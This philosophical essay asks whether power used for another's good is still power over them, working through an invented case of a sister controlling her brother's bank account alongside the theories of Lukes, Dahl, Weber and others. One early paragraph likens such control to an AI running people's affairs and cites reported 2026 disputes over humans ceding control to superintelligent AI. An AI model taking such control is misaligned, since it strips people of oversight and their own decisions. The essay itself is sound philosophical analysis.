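# Whether power exercised in others' interests still counts as power over them

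## The question and the terms it needs

The standard examples of people with power over others are slaveholders, tyrants and husbands in patriarchal societies, who get their way at the expense of those beneath them. But parents, guardians and trustees also hold great power, and some of them use it only for the good of the people in their care. Philosophers disagree about whether this is still power over those people, whether it leaves them unfree, and whether they have any grounds to complain.

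An invented case shows what they disagree about. Ben is an adult of sound mind with his own money in a bank account, but the bank follows only his sister Ana's instructions, and he cannot take back control unless she agrees. She pays for whatever he asks her to and spends his money only as he wishes. In the years this has gone on, he has never complained.

Whether Ana has power over Ben, whether she dominates him, and whether anything is wrong are separate questions, and a person could consistently give them different answers. Someone might say that Ana has power over Ben, since she could stop his rent payments tomorrow, but that she doesn't dominate him, since he lives exactly as he likes. If Ben had twice handed his savings to fraudsters, and only Ana's sole control would prevent a third time, someone else might say that she dominates him and is right to do so. The political theorist Steven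 Lukes leaves room for that answer in *Power* (2005), where he wonders whether justified paternalism is really justified domination, and whether people who refuse to wear seat belts just need to be dominated. And if Ana shows Ben's bank statements to her friends to amuse them, she betrays a confidence, whatever one thinks about her control of the account.

The question about wrong can be asked of Ana or of the arrangement. Ana may have behaved impeccably while the arrangement is still bad, because a bank that shuts an adult out of his own money might be open to criticism even if his sister is not. Peter Morriss, whose study of power Lukes builds on, argues that a critic can condemn a social arrangement without blaming anybody for it. Lukes agrees that people can be powerless without anyone having schemed to make them so. But he doubts that the two judgments are as separate as Morriss thinks,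 since the powerful include those who could remedy someone's powerlessness and do not. Ana is in that position, because she could hand the account back.

An AI that ran people's affairs well and met no objection would have much the same relationship to them as Ana has to Ben. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies clashed in November 2026 over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all intellectual work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejected the idea and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

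### Two senses of domination

Lukes uses "domination" for power over people that stops them from living according to their own nature and judgment, and so works against their interests. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit use the word for being exposed to someone else's uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's choices, whether or not that capacity is used. Power is uncontrolled, or arbitrary, when the people exposed to it cannot check it.

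Nearly everyone who writes about domination thinks it is bad, which makes it easy to assume that its definition must include a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) distinguishes moralized definitions from non-moralized ones. A moralized definition builds a wrong into the meaning of the word, for instance by equating domination with the power to violate human rights. A non-moralized definition describes the power and leaves the moral judgment for afterwards. Similarly, one can define plagiarism as passing off someone else's academic work as one's own, and still hold that it is always wrong.

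With a moralized definition, we would have to decide whether Ana, or someone else, wrongs Ben before we could tell whether she dominates him, so the question about wrong would already be answered. The republican definition mostly avoids this problem, though commentators dispute how free of moral judgment Pettit's version is. Lukes's definition does require a view about what is good for Ben, but we can judge that his life is going badly without judging that Ana has wronged him.

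### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, whoever they affect. Thomas Hobbes used this sense in 1651 when he described power as a person's present means to get some apparent future good. Ana has the power to pay Ben's rent, leave it unpaid or empty the account. Ben also has this kind of power, because he can get his rent paid by asking Ana. Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, counts the capacity to bring things about with other people's assistance as an important form of social power. As long as Ana cooperates, Ben can buy roughly what he could buy if he held the card himself. But he needs her cooperation for every purchase, and she can make her own purchases without his.

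One agent has power over another when it can control or constrain what the other does. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, and much of the modern discussion starts from this definition. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), treats this as the minimum condition and describes several ways Alice might control Bob. She can directly affect how well his life goes, for example by breaking his arm. She can change his options, by threatening to have his arm broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets. Or she can change what he believes and wants, perhaps by showing him evidence that a leak would benefit society.

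Ana could use any of these routes. She could leave Ben's rent unpaid, refuse to pay for a train ticket to a city she dislikes, or tell him that his balance is lower than it is. She does none of these things. The tests for "power over" differ partly in whether being able to do them is enough to give her power over him.

English uses the word "power" for both power to and power over, which invites confusion. Lukes distinguishes them with two of Spinoza's Latin terms: *potentia*, the power of a thing to exist and act, and *potestas*, which Spinoza uses when one person is in the power of another. Lukes treats *potestas* as a special case of *potentia*, since having others in one's power is one of the things an agent may be able to do. Other writers, including Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg, regard power to and power over as fundamentally different concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of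 Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) notes. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, treats them as two aspects of a single concept of social power.

Who is right about that matters little in Ben's case, but a confusion that Abizadeh finds in the sociologist Max Weber matters more. Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. Abizadeh argues that power over someone is distinct from power to prevail against resistance, and that writers have persistently merged the two. Merging them obscures benevolent power because it makes the absence of resistance look like the absence of power. Ben has never resisted anything Ana did, but that doesn't settle whether she has power over him.

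Power over also varies in amount. Lazar measures it by its degree (how large and how reliable the effects on a person are), its scope (how much of the person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one agent has it over). Whatever power Ana has over Ben would be high in degree, since his food and housing depend on the account. Its scope would be wide but not total, since she cannot pick his friends, though she can decline to pay for dinner with them. Its concentration would be low, since it covers only one person. A manager who held ten thousand such accounts and treated each client as Ana treats Ben might have no more power over any one of them than Ana has over him, but far more power overall.

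### Having a power and using it

In describing power, Dahl wrote first of what A *can* get B to do, which is a capacity, and a little later of a successful attempt by A, which is an event. Lukes insists that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use or need to use, and he warns against two ways of losing sight of this.

People commit what he calls the exercise fallacy when they equate power with its use, and the vehicle fallacy when they equate it with the resources that make it possible, such as money or weapons. Lukes observes that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and found that this was not the same as having power. In Ana's case, the vehicle is her authority at the bank. If a court froze the account, she would still have the signed forms, but she could no longer pay for anything or refuse to.

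Ana uses her power every week to move Ben's money, but she has never used her ability to move it against his wishes, or to leave it where it is when he wants it moved. Lukes, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, notes that human powers are typically two-way, meaning that an agent who can do something can usually also decline to do it. Making Ben's payments and refusing to make them would both be uses of the same ability. A refusal need not involve any visible act. If Ana stopped reading Ben's messages for a month, his bills would go unpaid, and Lukes would allow that a failure to act can be a use of power where others could reasonably expect the agent to step in.

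Morriss gives three contexts in which people talk about power, and each suggests a reason to care about Ana's ability even if she never uses it. In the practical context, people want to know who can help or hurt them. Brian Barry once remarked that the powerful in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe, and a swindler after Ben's savings would likewise have reason to start with Ana. The moral context concerns responsibility, and Ana is the person to ask when Ben's rent is late. In the evaluative context, people judge a whole society by whether its members can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others. A country in which most adults lived as Ben does might do well on needs and still raise questions about freedom from others' power.

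### What counts as Ben's good

Benevolent power is power that someone uses in another's interests, so the question needs some account of what interests are. We also need one to judge how great a power is. Lukes gives the example of two judges, only one of whom can pass a death sentence. That judge has the greater power because the outcome matters more to the people it affects. Lukes originally defined power partly in terms of interests, though he later changed his mind. He describes three ways of understanding interests.

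On the first reading, a person's interests are his preferences, as distinct from passing whims. People reveal some of their preferences by what they choose. When the choice is not on offer or nobody will listen, an observer has to work out what the person would choose if he could. This reading rests on the idea, which Lukes associates with Jeremy Bentham, that everyone is the best judge of his own interests.

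A second reading identifies interests with basic needs, the things people generally require to live a life that is satisfactory by their own standards, whatever those are. Most lists include health, adequate food, shelter, bodily integrity and personal security. People have these interests whether or not they want these things, so conditions that damage a man's health are against his interests in this sense even if he seeks them out.

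On Lukes's remaining reading, a person's interests consist in what makes up a worthwhile life, rather than in needs, which are only the conditions for one. These interests lie in the long-term aims around which he shapes his life, or in his judgments about which of his own desires are worth having. What makes a life worthwhile is deeply controversial, and Lukes does not try to settle it, but he points out that people can prefer to live in ways that they themselves may recognize as bad for them.

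Suppose Ben, who plays the cello, asks Ana to spend the winter's heating money on a better instrument. If she pays, she serves his interests as preferences, because he wants this and has thought about it. But she damages his interests as basic needs, because he will live in a cold flat in January. Whether she serves his interest in a worthwhile life depends on how much the cello matters to him, and she probably does if he has built his life around music.

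In another case, Ben asks Ana to top up a betting account that he uses most evenings. He can afford the betting, so his basic needs are still met, and he wants the top-up. But when he is more reflective, he says those evenings are a waste of his life. If Ana pays, she satisfies his preference but works against his interest in a worthwhile life.

So if Ana spends only as Ben wishes, she serves his stated preferences, but not necessarily his good. If she instead spent only as was good for him, she would sometimes have to refuse what he wants. In either case she could fairly claim to use her control for Ben's benefit, and anyone proposing a theory of benevolent power has to specify which case it covers.

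### Paternalism

When Ana refuses for Ben's sake, she may be acting paternalistically, which means limiting someone's choices for that person's own good, possibly against his present wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions under which X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does it without Y's consent, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

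If Ana declines to buy the cello because she fears for Ben's health, she appears to meet all three conditions. She would not meet the third if her real motive were dislike of the noise. She would not meet the second if Ben had asked her beforehand to block any purchase that used some of the heating money. Ben can fail to consent without objecting, because he may not know what Ana is doing, as when she quietly cancels an order and lets him think the shop ran out.

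The condition about liberty is the hardest to apply, as the encyclopedia entry shows with a family very like this one. A father doubts that one of his children can handle money. He leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's best interests. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty or autonomy anyone has interfered with. Ben's position seems importantly different because the money is already his. If Ana took over the account for his own good without asking him, doing so may have been paternalistic even though every payment since has followed his wishes.

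Paternalists also differ in what they will interfere with. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. A strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem mistaken or irrational. If Ben wants an antique cello and Ana blocks the purchase because the dealer is passing off a factory cello as one, she corrects a mistake about the facts and leaves his aims alone. If she blocks it because she thinks a grown man should have given up music by now, she puts her idea of a worthwhile life in place of his, though Ben might not be able to tell the two refusals apart.

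## How Lukes dropped harm from the definition of power

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. Ana affects Ben every week, but she doesn't exercise power over him by this definition as long as she spends his money as he wishes and his wishes do him no harm. The second edition (2005) keeps the 1974 text almost unaltered and adds two chapters in which Lukes admits that the definition was a mistake.

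### Why the definition included harm

On page 30 of the second edition, Lukes starts from the idea that A in some way affects B, which he takes to lie behind all talk of power. That idea is far too broad. A man who buys the last loaf in a shop affects the next customer, but nobody would call him powerful for it. Anyone studying power in a society needs a way to pick out the effects that matter, and Lukes picked out those that damage people's interests.

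Lukes believed that his opponents already used the same concept of power. The pluralists, Dahl and his followers, looked for power in open policy disputes and asked who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep complaints from reaching a decision. Lukes argued that they can even prevent complaints from arising by shaping what people believe and want, which he called the third dimension of power. He attributed the disagreement among these three views to different ideas of what interests are. For the pluralists, interests were the policy preferences that people show by taking part in politics. Bachrach and Baratz also counted grievances that the political system ignores. Lukes added what people would want if they were able to make the choice.

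A problem about evidence also helped shape the definition. When we say that A exercised power over B, we imply that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. If they are openly in conflict, we already know what B would have done, because he was trying to do it. On page 44 Lukes suggests that this is one reason so many writers mistook open conflict for an essential part of power. He dropped that requirement, so B could be content and still be under A's power, provided that his contentment concealed some harm to his interests. But the definition excludes anyone who is content and unharmed yet still under another person's power, as Ben appears to be.

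Calling something power in this sense also comes close to making an accusation. Lukes points out on page 37 that saying something is in a person's interests implies that he has a provisional claim to it. So anyone who says that Ana exercises power over Ben, in the 1974 sense, implies that Ben has a provisional complaint against her. She might have a good answer to it, but we can no longer establish that she has power over him before asking whether he has a complaint.

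### Power, influence and agreed authority

Lukes has other terms for what Ana does when she pays the rent. On pages 35 and 36 he maps power and related concepts, using terms adapted from Bachrach and Baratz. In their usage, A coerces B by threatening to deprive B of something, and uses force by leaving B no choice about whether to comply. A manipulates B when B complies without recognizing the source or exact nature of the demand. A influences B by changing what B does without threatening a severe loss. A has authority over B when B complies because the command seems reasonable by B's own values, or because B accepts the procedure behind it.

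The map classifies A's effect on B by whether their interests conflict. If they do, A exercises power, and the main examples are coercion, force and manipulation. Lukes counts encouragement, persuasion and inducements as influence but not power when there is no such conflict. Authority can be a form of power, but not when B accepts it and their interests do not conflict.

So Ana merely influences Ben when she encourages him to save for a holiday. If he lets her set his monthly budget because she is better with figures, she has authority over him but no power, as long as the budget suits them both. If she threatens not to pay the rent unless he gives up the cello, she exercises power over him by coercing him.

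Lukes was inclined to say both that rational persuasion is a form of power and that it isn't, and he saw no way to resolve the conflict. Suppose Ana shows Ben last winter's gas bill and he decides against buying a new cello. She has caused him to do something he would not otherwise have done, which suggests that she exercised power over him. But he accepted her reasons freely, so one might say that the reasons, rather than Ana, changed his mind.

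He drew the map partly to answer two writers who had built their concepts of power on agreement. The sociologist Talcott Parsons defined power as a general capacity to get the members of a collective to meet binding obligations. The obligations had to get their legitimacy from serving collective goals, and anyone who refused to meet them could expect sanctions. Parsons did not count threats without that legitimacy as power. He compared power to credit. A bank can lend more than it keeps in its vault if its depositors trust it, and rulers whom people have good reason to trust can similarly achieve things that everyone wants and benefits from.

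The political theorist Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert. On her account, power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together, so a ruler is "in power" only because a number of people have empowered him to act in their name. She considered violence the opposite of power, so she agreed with Montesquieu that tyranny is the most violent and least powerful form of government.

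Lukes grants that both definitions are rationally defensible, but on page 34 he gives two reasons for preferring his own. The first is that Parsons and Arendt depart from what people have usually meant by power. They focus on "power to" and neglect "power over", and so they miss what made power interesting to study, namely how some people secure others' compliance by overcoming or heading off their opposition. The second is that Lukes can express more with his scheme. He can say everything Parsons and Arendt want to say about cooperation by calling it influence, whereas Parsons cannot describe unjustified coercion as power. Lukes quotes the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who complained that authoritative decisions often serve sectional interests and that Parsons had defined this fact out of consideration.

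The argument about expressiveness also counts against Lukes's own map. Suppose a friend encourages Ben to pay his rent on time. On Lukes's 1974 account, Ana and the friend both influence Ben, and neither has power over him. But Ben can ignore the friend and pay late, while he cannot pay at all unless Ana agrees. This difference does not depend on a conflict of interests, and the map does not capture it. Lukes accused Parsons and Arendt of making coercion disappear "by definitional fiat", but his own definition excluded Ana's control over Ben in much the same way.

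A definition based on agreement would not capture it either. Arendt would say that Ana has power as long as Ben supports her, but the bank would keep following her instructions even if he withdrew his support.

### Power used for someone's own good

Lukes did see a difficulty about benevolence, which he discusses in a single paragraph on pages 36–37. Suppose A and B want different things now, but what A wants is in B's real interests, meaning what B would choose if he chose independently of the power he is under. Can A exercise power over B for B's own good? Ana's refusal to let the heating money be spent on a cello is such a case if Ben, thinking it over by himself, would choose to stay warm.

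One possible reply is that Ana does exercise power over Ben, but only in the short term. Their preferences conflict and hers prevail. Once Ben recognizes that staying warm is in his interests, they no longer want different things, and the power relation ends. Lukes calls power of this kind "self-annihilating".

A different reply is that when B objects or resists, all or most attempts to control him violate his autonomy, in which he has a real interest. So when A violates B's autonomy by exercising power over him, A cannot be acting in his real interests. Ben keeps a warm flat, but he loses a decision that was his to make. On this view, Ana does exercise power over Ben, because she damages one of his interests, but she does not exercise it for his good.

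Neither reply denies that Ana has power over Ben when she refuses him. The 1974 text excludes benevolent power where A and B agree and nobody suffers, as when Ana pays the rent. When A paternalistically overrides what B wants, A still has power under the text's account, and the question is whether that power is temporary or not really benevolent.

Lukes found a danger in each reply. The appeal to short-term power might seem to provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny", because any tyrant can say that his subjects will thank him later. The appeal to autonomy defends against tyranny, but Lukes called this defence anarchist because it turns all or most influence into power. If every successful attempt to steer a reluctant person violates his autonomy, a doctor who nags a smoker into quitting exercises power over him, as a jailer does over a prisoner.

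Although the appeal to autonomy attracted him, Lukes was inclined to choose the reply about short-term power. He hoped to contain the danger of that reply by requiring that B, not A, decide what B's real interests are. B has to do this by choosing with some autonomy and independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. Ana could not justify her refusal simply by saying that Ben would agree with her if he were thinking clearly.

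That protects Ben against a sister who is wrong or dishonest about his interests, but the reply is still odd. Suppose Ben changes his mind in December and is glad that Ana refused. According to the reply, her power over him has ended. But she still controls the account and can refuse him again if he changes his mind back in February. His agreement affects whether she is frustrating his wishes, but not what she is able to do. If her power depended on his agreement, it would end or return each time he changed his mind.

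As Lukes states it, the appeal to autonomy also doesn't cover the years when Ben asked for things and Ana paid for them, because it applies only when B objects or resists. Someone could extend it by arguing that having to ask is already a loss of autonomy. Ana would then damage Ben's interests just by keeping control of his account, and the 1974 definition could cover her. But Lukes didn't argue for this, and it needs a separate argument because Ben lives as he likes and doesn't appear to mind asking.

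### What Lukes took back

In the introduction to the second edition (p. 12), Lukes writes that his definition of power was a mistake because it confused power with its exercise, and because "you can be powerful by satisfying and advancing others' interests". He now says that the 1974 text was about domination, which is only one kind of power. On page 83 he remarks that many writers have simply assumed that having power means acting against others' interests, and in a note he includes himself among them.

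Lukes is more thorough on page 109, where he finds five faults in the old definition. It covered only the exercise of power, and only power over others. It equated making people dependent with dominating them, and so neglected the many ways power over people can be productive or compatible with their dignity. Its account of interests was perfunctory and assumed that each person's interests form a unity. It also reduced every power relation to a relation between a single A and a single B.

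Ben's situation illustrates most of these faults. A definition that looks only at exercises of power misses Ana's unused ability to go against his wishes. Ben also has several interests rather than one, including music, staying warm and perhaps running his own affairs, and Ana may be unable to serve them all. A picture of one A facing one B leaves out the bank, whose rules give Ana her control.

Lukes also uses marriage as an example (p. 65). One partner may dominate the other in some dealings but not others, and on some matters their interests may not conflict. In a note, he describes a husband who thinks his wife takes his clothes to the laundromat because she accepts that this is her job. She actually goes to see her friends, or perhaps because she is having an affair. The trip suits them both, though not for the reason the husband supposes, and an observer who asked only whether he was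 acting against her interests would learn very little about the marriage.

Lukes's admission on page 12 contains two corrections, one about capacity and one about harm. He could have made only the first, by saying that A has power over B when A is *able* to affect B contrary to B's interests. That would have been enough to count Ana as having power over Ben, because she could empty his account tomorrow. It would also have counted most parents, guardians and trustees, since nearly all of them could do harm if they chose.

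Removing harm from the definition altogether makes a difference when A can control B only for B's good. Imagine a team doctor who may order a player off the pitch only if he has failed a concussion test. The player wants to stay on, but he obeys. If we count his health as his interest here, and not his wish to finish the match, the doctor cannot use this authority against his interests. Even a definition that required only the possibility of harm would then imply that the doctor has no power over him. The player would probably disagree, and so would Lukes in 2005.

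In place of the old definition, Lukes proposes on page 65 that power in social life is the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. Interests therefore still matter, but mainly for measuring power, as in the case of the two judges. Lukes asks whether someone who can either help or harm you has more power than someone who can do only one of these, and how to compare affecting many people slightly with affecting a few deeply. He concludes that the concept of power contains no rule for deciding.

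When Lukes returned to the three-dimensional theory in the second edition, he changed the definition of power in a way that alters who has power over whom. His interests had hardly changed. He still wanted to know how the powerful secure the compliance of those they dominate, and on page 110 he defends that question as one that has occupied writers from Hobbes to Foucault. Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* describes him as shifting his language slightly, towards "power as domination", which is fair as an account of his interests but understates the change in the definition.

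Lukes says on page 63 that reasonable people can agree about the facts and disagree about where power lies. He denies that this makes such disputes idle, because how people think about power can help to keep a relationship going or expose how it works. The earlier and later Lukes could agree on every fact about Ana and Ben, down to the wording of the bank's instructions, and disagree only about whether to say "power". Even so, a researcher who used the 1974 definition to list the people with power over Ben would leave out his sister, and the omission would not be apparent until she refused to pay.

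In the third edition, published in 2021, Lukes kept the 1974 essay and the chapters that correct it. Lukes also added two chapters, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension", which develop the theory and apply it to empirical cases. In a reply to the political scientist Keith Dowding from the same period, Lukes was still asking why people subject to domination seem to acquiesce willingly. Dowding thought the powerful might just be lucky, but Lukes thought power was the likelier explanation. The March 2026 edition has another introduction by Lukes and the same five chapters, so the book still contains both the old definition and its retraction.

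### Constraint and compliance

The 2005 account of power over others starts from Spinoza's *potestas*, or having another person in one's power. Spinoza held that a person is free to the extent that he can repel force, avenge any harm done to him and, in general, live as his own nature and judgment dictate. Lukes quotes Spinoza's list of the ways one man can have another in his power (p. 86): he can tie him up, take away his means of defence and escape, frighten him, or bind him so closely by a service that the other would rather please his benefactor than himself and would rather follow his benefactor's judgment than his own. According to Spinoza, the first two methods control only the body, while fear and favours also control the mind, but only as long as the fear or hope lasts.

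Spinoza already recognized that one person can have another in his power by doing him good, but he did not think that this could be harmless. Lukes observes in a note on page 157 that Spinoza does not distinguish domination from beneficial dependence, and assumes that all *potestas* is dominating. Lukes wants to distinguish the two, so he needs a test for *potestas* that does not mention harm.

Lukes defines power over others, on page 74 and again on pages 83 and 84, as the ability to constrain the choices they face and thereby secure their compliance. Both abilities are necessary. If Ana could make Ben's train fare conditional on his dropping a friend, but he would walk instead of complying, she could impose a constraint without having power over him in that matter. The compliance may be willing or unwilling, and the power is coercive if it is unwilling. Under this definition, it does not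 matter whether the person who complies is better or worse off.

To apply the test, we ask what would happen if Ana constrained Ben's choices. Suppose she told him that she would pay next month's rent only if he stopped playing the cello after nine in the evening. He has no other money, so he would very likely stop. She therefore has power over him now, even though she has never attached a condition to anything. If he had a second income that she couldn't touch, he might refuse, and she would have less power over him.

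The test also explains how Ana differs from the friend whose encouragement Ben can ignore, even if we suppose that Ben always takes this friend's advice. Lukes distinguishes what an agent can bring about only in present conditions from what the agent could bring about in a range of conditions, including against resistance (p. 75). The friend can get Ben to do things only while he trusts her, so she would lose all influence over him if they fell out. The bank would still take Ana's instructions even if Ben fell out with her.

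The requirement of compliance fits one part of the case less well. When Ana doesn't pay for the cello, Ben doesn't get one, but it isn't obvious that he complies with anything. Lukes treats physical control and confinement as force, and in the same notes he agrees with a late view of Foucault's that power holds between people who keep some freedom. On a strict reading, then, withholding the money is more like force than power, since Ben can't choose whether to go along with it. In practice the distinction would rarely help Ana, because anyone who can withhold another person's rent can also attach conditions to it. Ben could then choose between meeting the conditions and losing his home.

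### Where the harm went

Lukes still thought that the cases that first interested him involved harm, but he moved harm into the definition of domination. On page 84, following the philosopher Amy Allen, he says that the power to constrain must be broader than domination. Leaving masochists aside, he says, domination works against the interests of the dominated, whereas being in someone's power sometimes serves a person's interests or at least does not harm them. He takes examples of beneficial power from Thomas Wartenberg and of dignified dependence from Richard Sennett.

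Lukes then defines domination twice. On page 85 it is the ability to constrain people's choices in a way that stops them living by their own nature and judgment. On page 86 he adds that domination is present wherever power furthers, or does not harm, the interests of the powerful and "bears negatively" on the interests of those subject to it. This second definition is recognizably his 1974 definition of power, except that it describes a capacity rather than its exercise. Harm to B's interests is no longer required for A to have power over B, only for that power to count as domination.

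Lukes rejects two other definitions of domination that don't mention harm (pages 111 and 112). Weber defined domination as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. Lukes thinks this is too wide because it would include a sports team whose members willingly obey their coach and play better for it. The political scientist Ian Shapiro confines domination to illegitimate uses of power. But powerful people can shape what others regard as legitimate, and if legitimacy depends on prevailing beliefs, those who do this most successfully would not count as dominating anybody.

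*What's Wrong with Domination?* (2008) raises a different problem. It argues that Lukes is preoccupied with the condition of being dominated and never adequately defines dominance or the relationship between the two, so he has trouble distinguishing domination from social control in general. The criticism has some force in Ben's case. If Ben cannot live as his own judgment dictates, his upbringing might be as much to blame as his sister, and we can't tell which from his condition alone. Lukes offers some reply on page 113, where he borrows Charles Taylor's idea that domination has to be an imposition on a person's desires or interests, not just any influence on them. But he says very little about the dominating side. For instance, he does not explain what we should conclude if Ana gave up every Sunday to do Ben's accounts, so that her power damaged her own interests as well as his.

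Under the 2005 definitions, Ana has power over Ben when she pays for what he wants and it does him no harm, but she doesn't appear to dominate him. When she blocks the purchase of the fake antique cello, she constrains him to serve his own aim, and that looks like beneficial power too. If she refuses to pay because she thinks he should have outgrown music, she dominates him, because she overrides his judgment about how to live.

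Ana might even dominate Ben without refusing him anything. Lukes suggests on pages 116 and 117 that "judgment" can mean practical wisdom, the mature ability to apply principles to particular circumstances. He says domination can consist in stifling this ability in others, as authoritarian families do when they treat their members like children. Ben hasn't had to compare two prices or plan for a bill in years. If he has lost the ability to do so, Ana's help has damaged his judgment while satisfying all his preferences. Lukes also considers an account, based on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, on which domination restricts people's capabilities for a fully human life, including the capability to shape that life by their own practical reason. On that account, too, we would want to know what Ben still decides for himself as well as whether he gets what he asks for.

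Ana's refusal to spend the heating money is harder to classify because Lukes's two definitions of domination can lead to different conclusions. The definition on page 86 covers interests in all three of Lukes's senses. The refusal goes against Ben's preference, so if damage to his interests in any one sense is enough, Ana dominates him. But on page 85 Lukes says that being subject to power is not domination when the restrictions on choice are not really, or not merely, invasions of freedom, and the power promotes people's ability to live by their own nature and judgment. If Ben's considered judgment is that he should stay warm, Ana's refusal may help him live by it.

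Lukes raises the possibility that justified paternalism is justified domination rather than beneficial power, but gives no argument that would settle the matter. The distinction would matter to Ana even if she was right about the heating. If her refusal was beneficial power, she has nothing to regret and could refuse in the same way next winter. If it was justified domination, she did something to Ben that needed a justification, and she ought to look for a way to keep him warm without controlling his money.

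## What marks power over others when no one is harmed

If Ana can have power over Ben without harming him, something else must distinguish that power from the ordinary ways people affect one another, such as taking the last loaf in the shop. In 2005, Lukes proposed that the difference is the ability to constrain people's choices and secure their compliance. Weber and Dahl had already proposed tests that don't depend on harm, and several recent writers have proposed others.

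### Getting one's way against resistance

Weber defines power as the chance of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. He adds, in a passage that *The four dimensions of power* (2020) quotes, that the basis of this chance doesn't matter. It could be wealth, a gun or other people's affection. He also doesn't require the will to be selfish.

If "despite resistance" means that somebody actually resists, then Ana has no power over Ben, a government that makes seat belts compulsory has power only over the drivers who refuse to wear them, and people can free themselves from power by giving up. *Power Transformers* (1998), an article in the philosophy of education, discusses the teaching of Afrikaans to students under apartheid. One might call this teaching benevolent, since many of the students' likely employers spoke the language. The students boycotted their schools anyway, because the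 "50-50" language policy represented the system that oppressed them. On this reading, the authorities gained power over those students when the boycott began. It is more natural to say that the boycott challenged a power the authorities already had.

Who Rules America's *studying power* quotes another translation of Weber, in which people realize their will "even against the resistance of others". The word "even" suggests a hypothetical test, which is whether A would get his way if B resisted. Ana and the team doctor would, but the friend whose encouragement Ben can ignore would not. A seat-belt law gives the state power over every driver, including those who would have buckled up without it, since the police could fine any of them for not wearing a seat belt.

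A benevolent person can have power over someone without wanting it, and even without being able to give it up. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian marriage law gave him over his wife. Even if Mill refused to use it, he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to. He couldn't give it up either, since that would have taken a change in the law.

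The hypothetical reading handles most benevolent cases well, but it needs an amendment. Suppose Ana marries a man Ben can't stand. Ben argues, sulks and stays away from the wedding, but she goes ahead. She has carried out her will despite his resistance, but the marriage gives her no power over him. This is one way to see why Abizadeh separates power over people from power to prevail against resistance. For Ana to have power over Ben, she must be able to get her way about what *he* does or is able to do.

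Abizadeh also describes a charismatic prophet whose admirers serve her wishes before she is aware of having them, and he says that she wields power over people. Yet if an admirer lost his faith and left, she might be unable to stop him. The same may be true of a therapist whose client follows every suggestion but could cancel the next appointment. It seems better to say that both women have power over others than to deny it, though their power would fail in exactly the circumstances in which Ana's would hold. An ability to overcome resistance makes power over people more secure, and anyone who adopts the hypothetical reading mistakes this security for the power itself.

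### Changing what someone does

Dahl's *The Concept of Power* starts with two men giving orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they do. The other, a policeman at an intersection, orders traffic to turn when it would normally go straight, and it turns. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he gets them to do something they would not otherwise do.

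Dahl turned this idea into a measure. Let *w* be something A might do and *x* something B might do in response. The amount of A's power over B, which Dahl calls *M*, is

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

where P stands for probability. Say that a patient has a 0.2 chance of accepting a treatment if her doctor doesn't mention it, and a 0.7 chance if he recommends it. The doctor's power over her in this matter is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It is 0.5 if the treatment cures her, and it is still 0.5 if the treatment is useless or makes her ill. Harm plays no part in the calculation, so benevolent power is as easy to describe as any other kind.

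*M* depends on the response sought and the means used to get it. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is unchanged, so Dahl's power is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so Dahl's power is 0.98. Jones would presumably learn something from the book, so this is an early example of paternalism by threat.

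*M* doesn't distinguish advice from compulsion, however. A court order that raised the patient's chance of treatment from 0.2 to 0.7 would score the same as the doctor's recommendation, though she can ignore the doctor without penalty. Dahl kept the measure broad deliberately because he was looking for the basic notion behind power, influence, control and authority. He used the first three words interchangeably but admitted that other purposes call for distinctions, and the question about benevolent power does. *Noumenal Power* also keeps the concept broad and morally neutral. It places power in "the space of reasons", the realm of justifications, and treats domination and coercion as particular forms of power. On an account like that, the doctor's influence can still count as power even though he moves his patient by giving her reasons.

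A more serious difficulty arises when A and B want the same thing. Suppose that 60 of a hundred drivers would wear seat belts without a law, and 95 wear them under one. Across the whole group, *M* is 0.35, but for each of the 60 willing drivers it is zero, although they live under the same law and would pay the same fine for not wearing one. Similarly, suppose a mother wants her son home by ten and would fetch him if he were late. Her measured power over him is zero on evenings when he already means to be home by ten and rises when a party tempts him to stay out, though nothing about her has changed.

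The mother is in much the same position as a farmer in Abizadeh's example, who needs rain and owns a rainmaking machine that she intends to use if the sky stays clear. It rains naturally, so she leaves the machine alone. In Abizadeh's view, she ensured that it would rain, though she didn't cause it. People with benevolent power are often in this position, because those in their care mostly do sensible things without being told.

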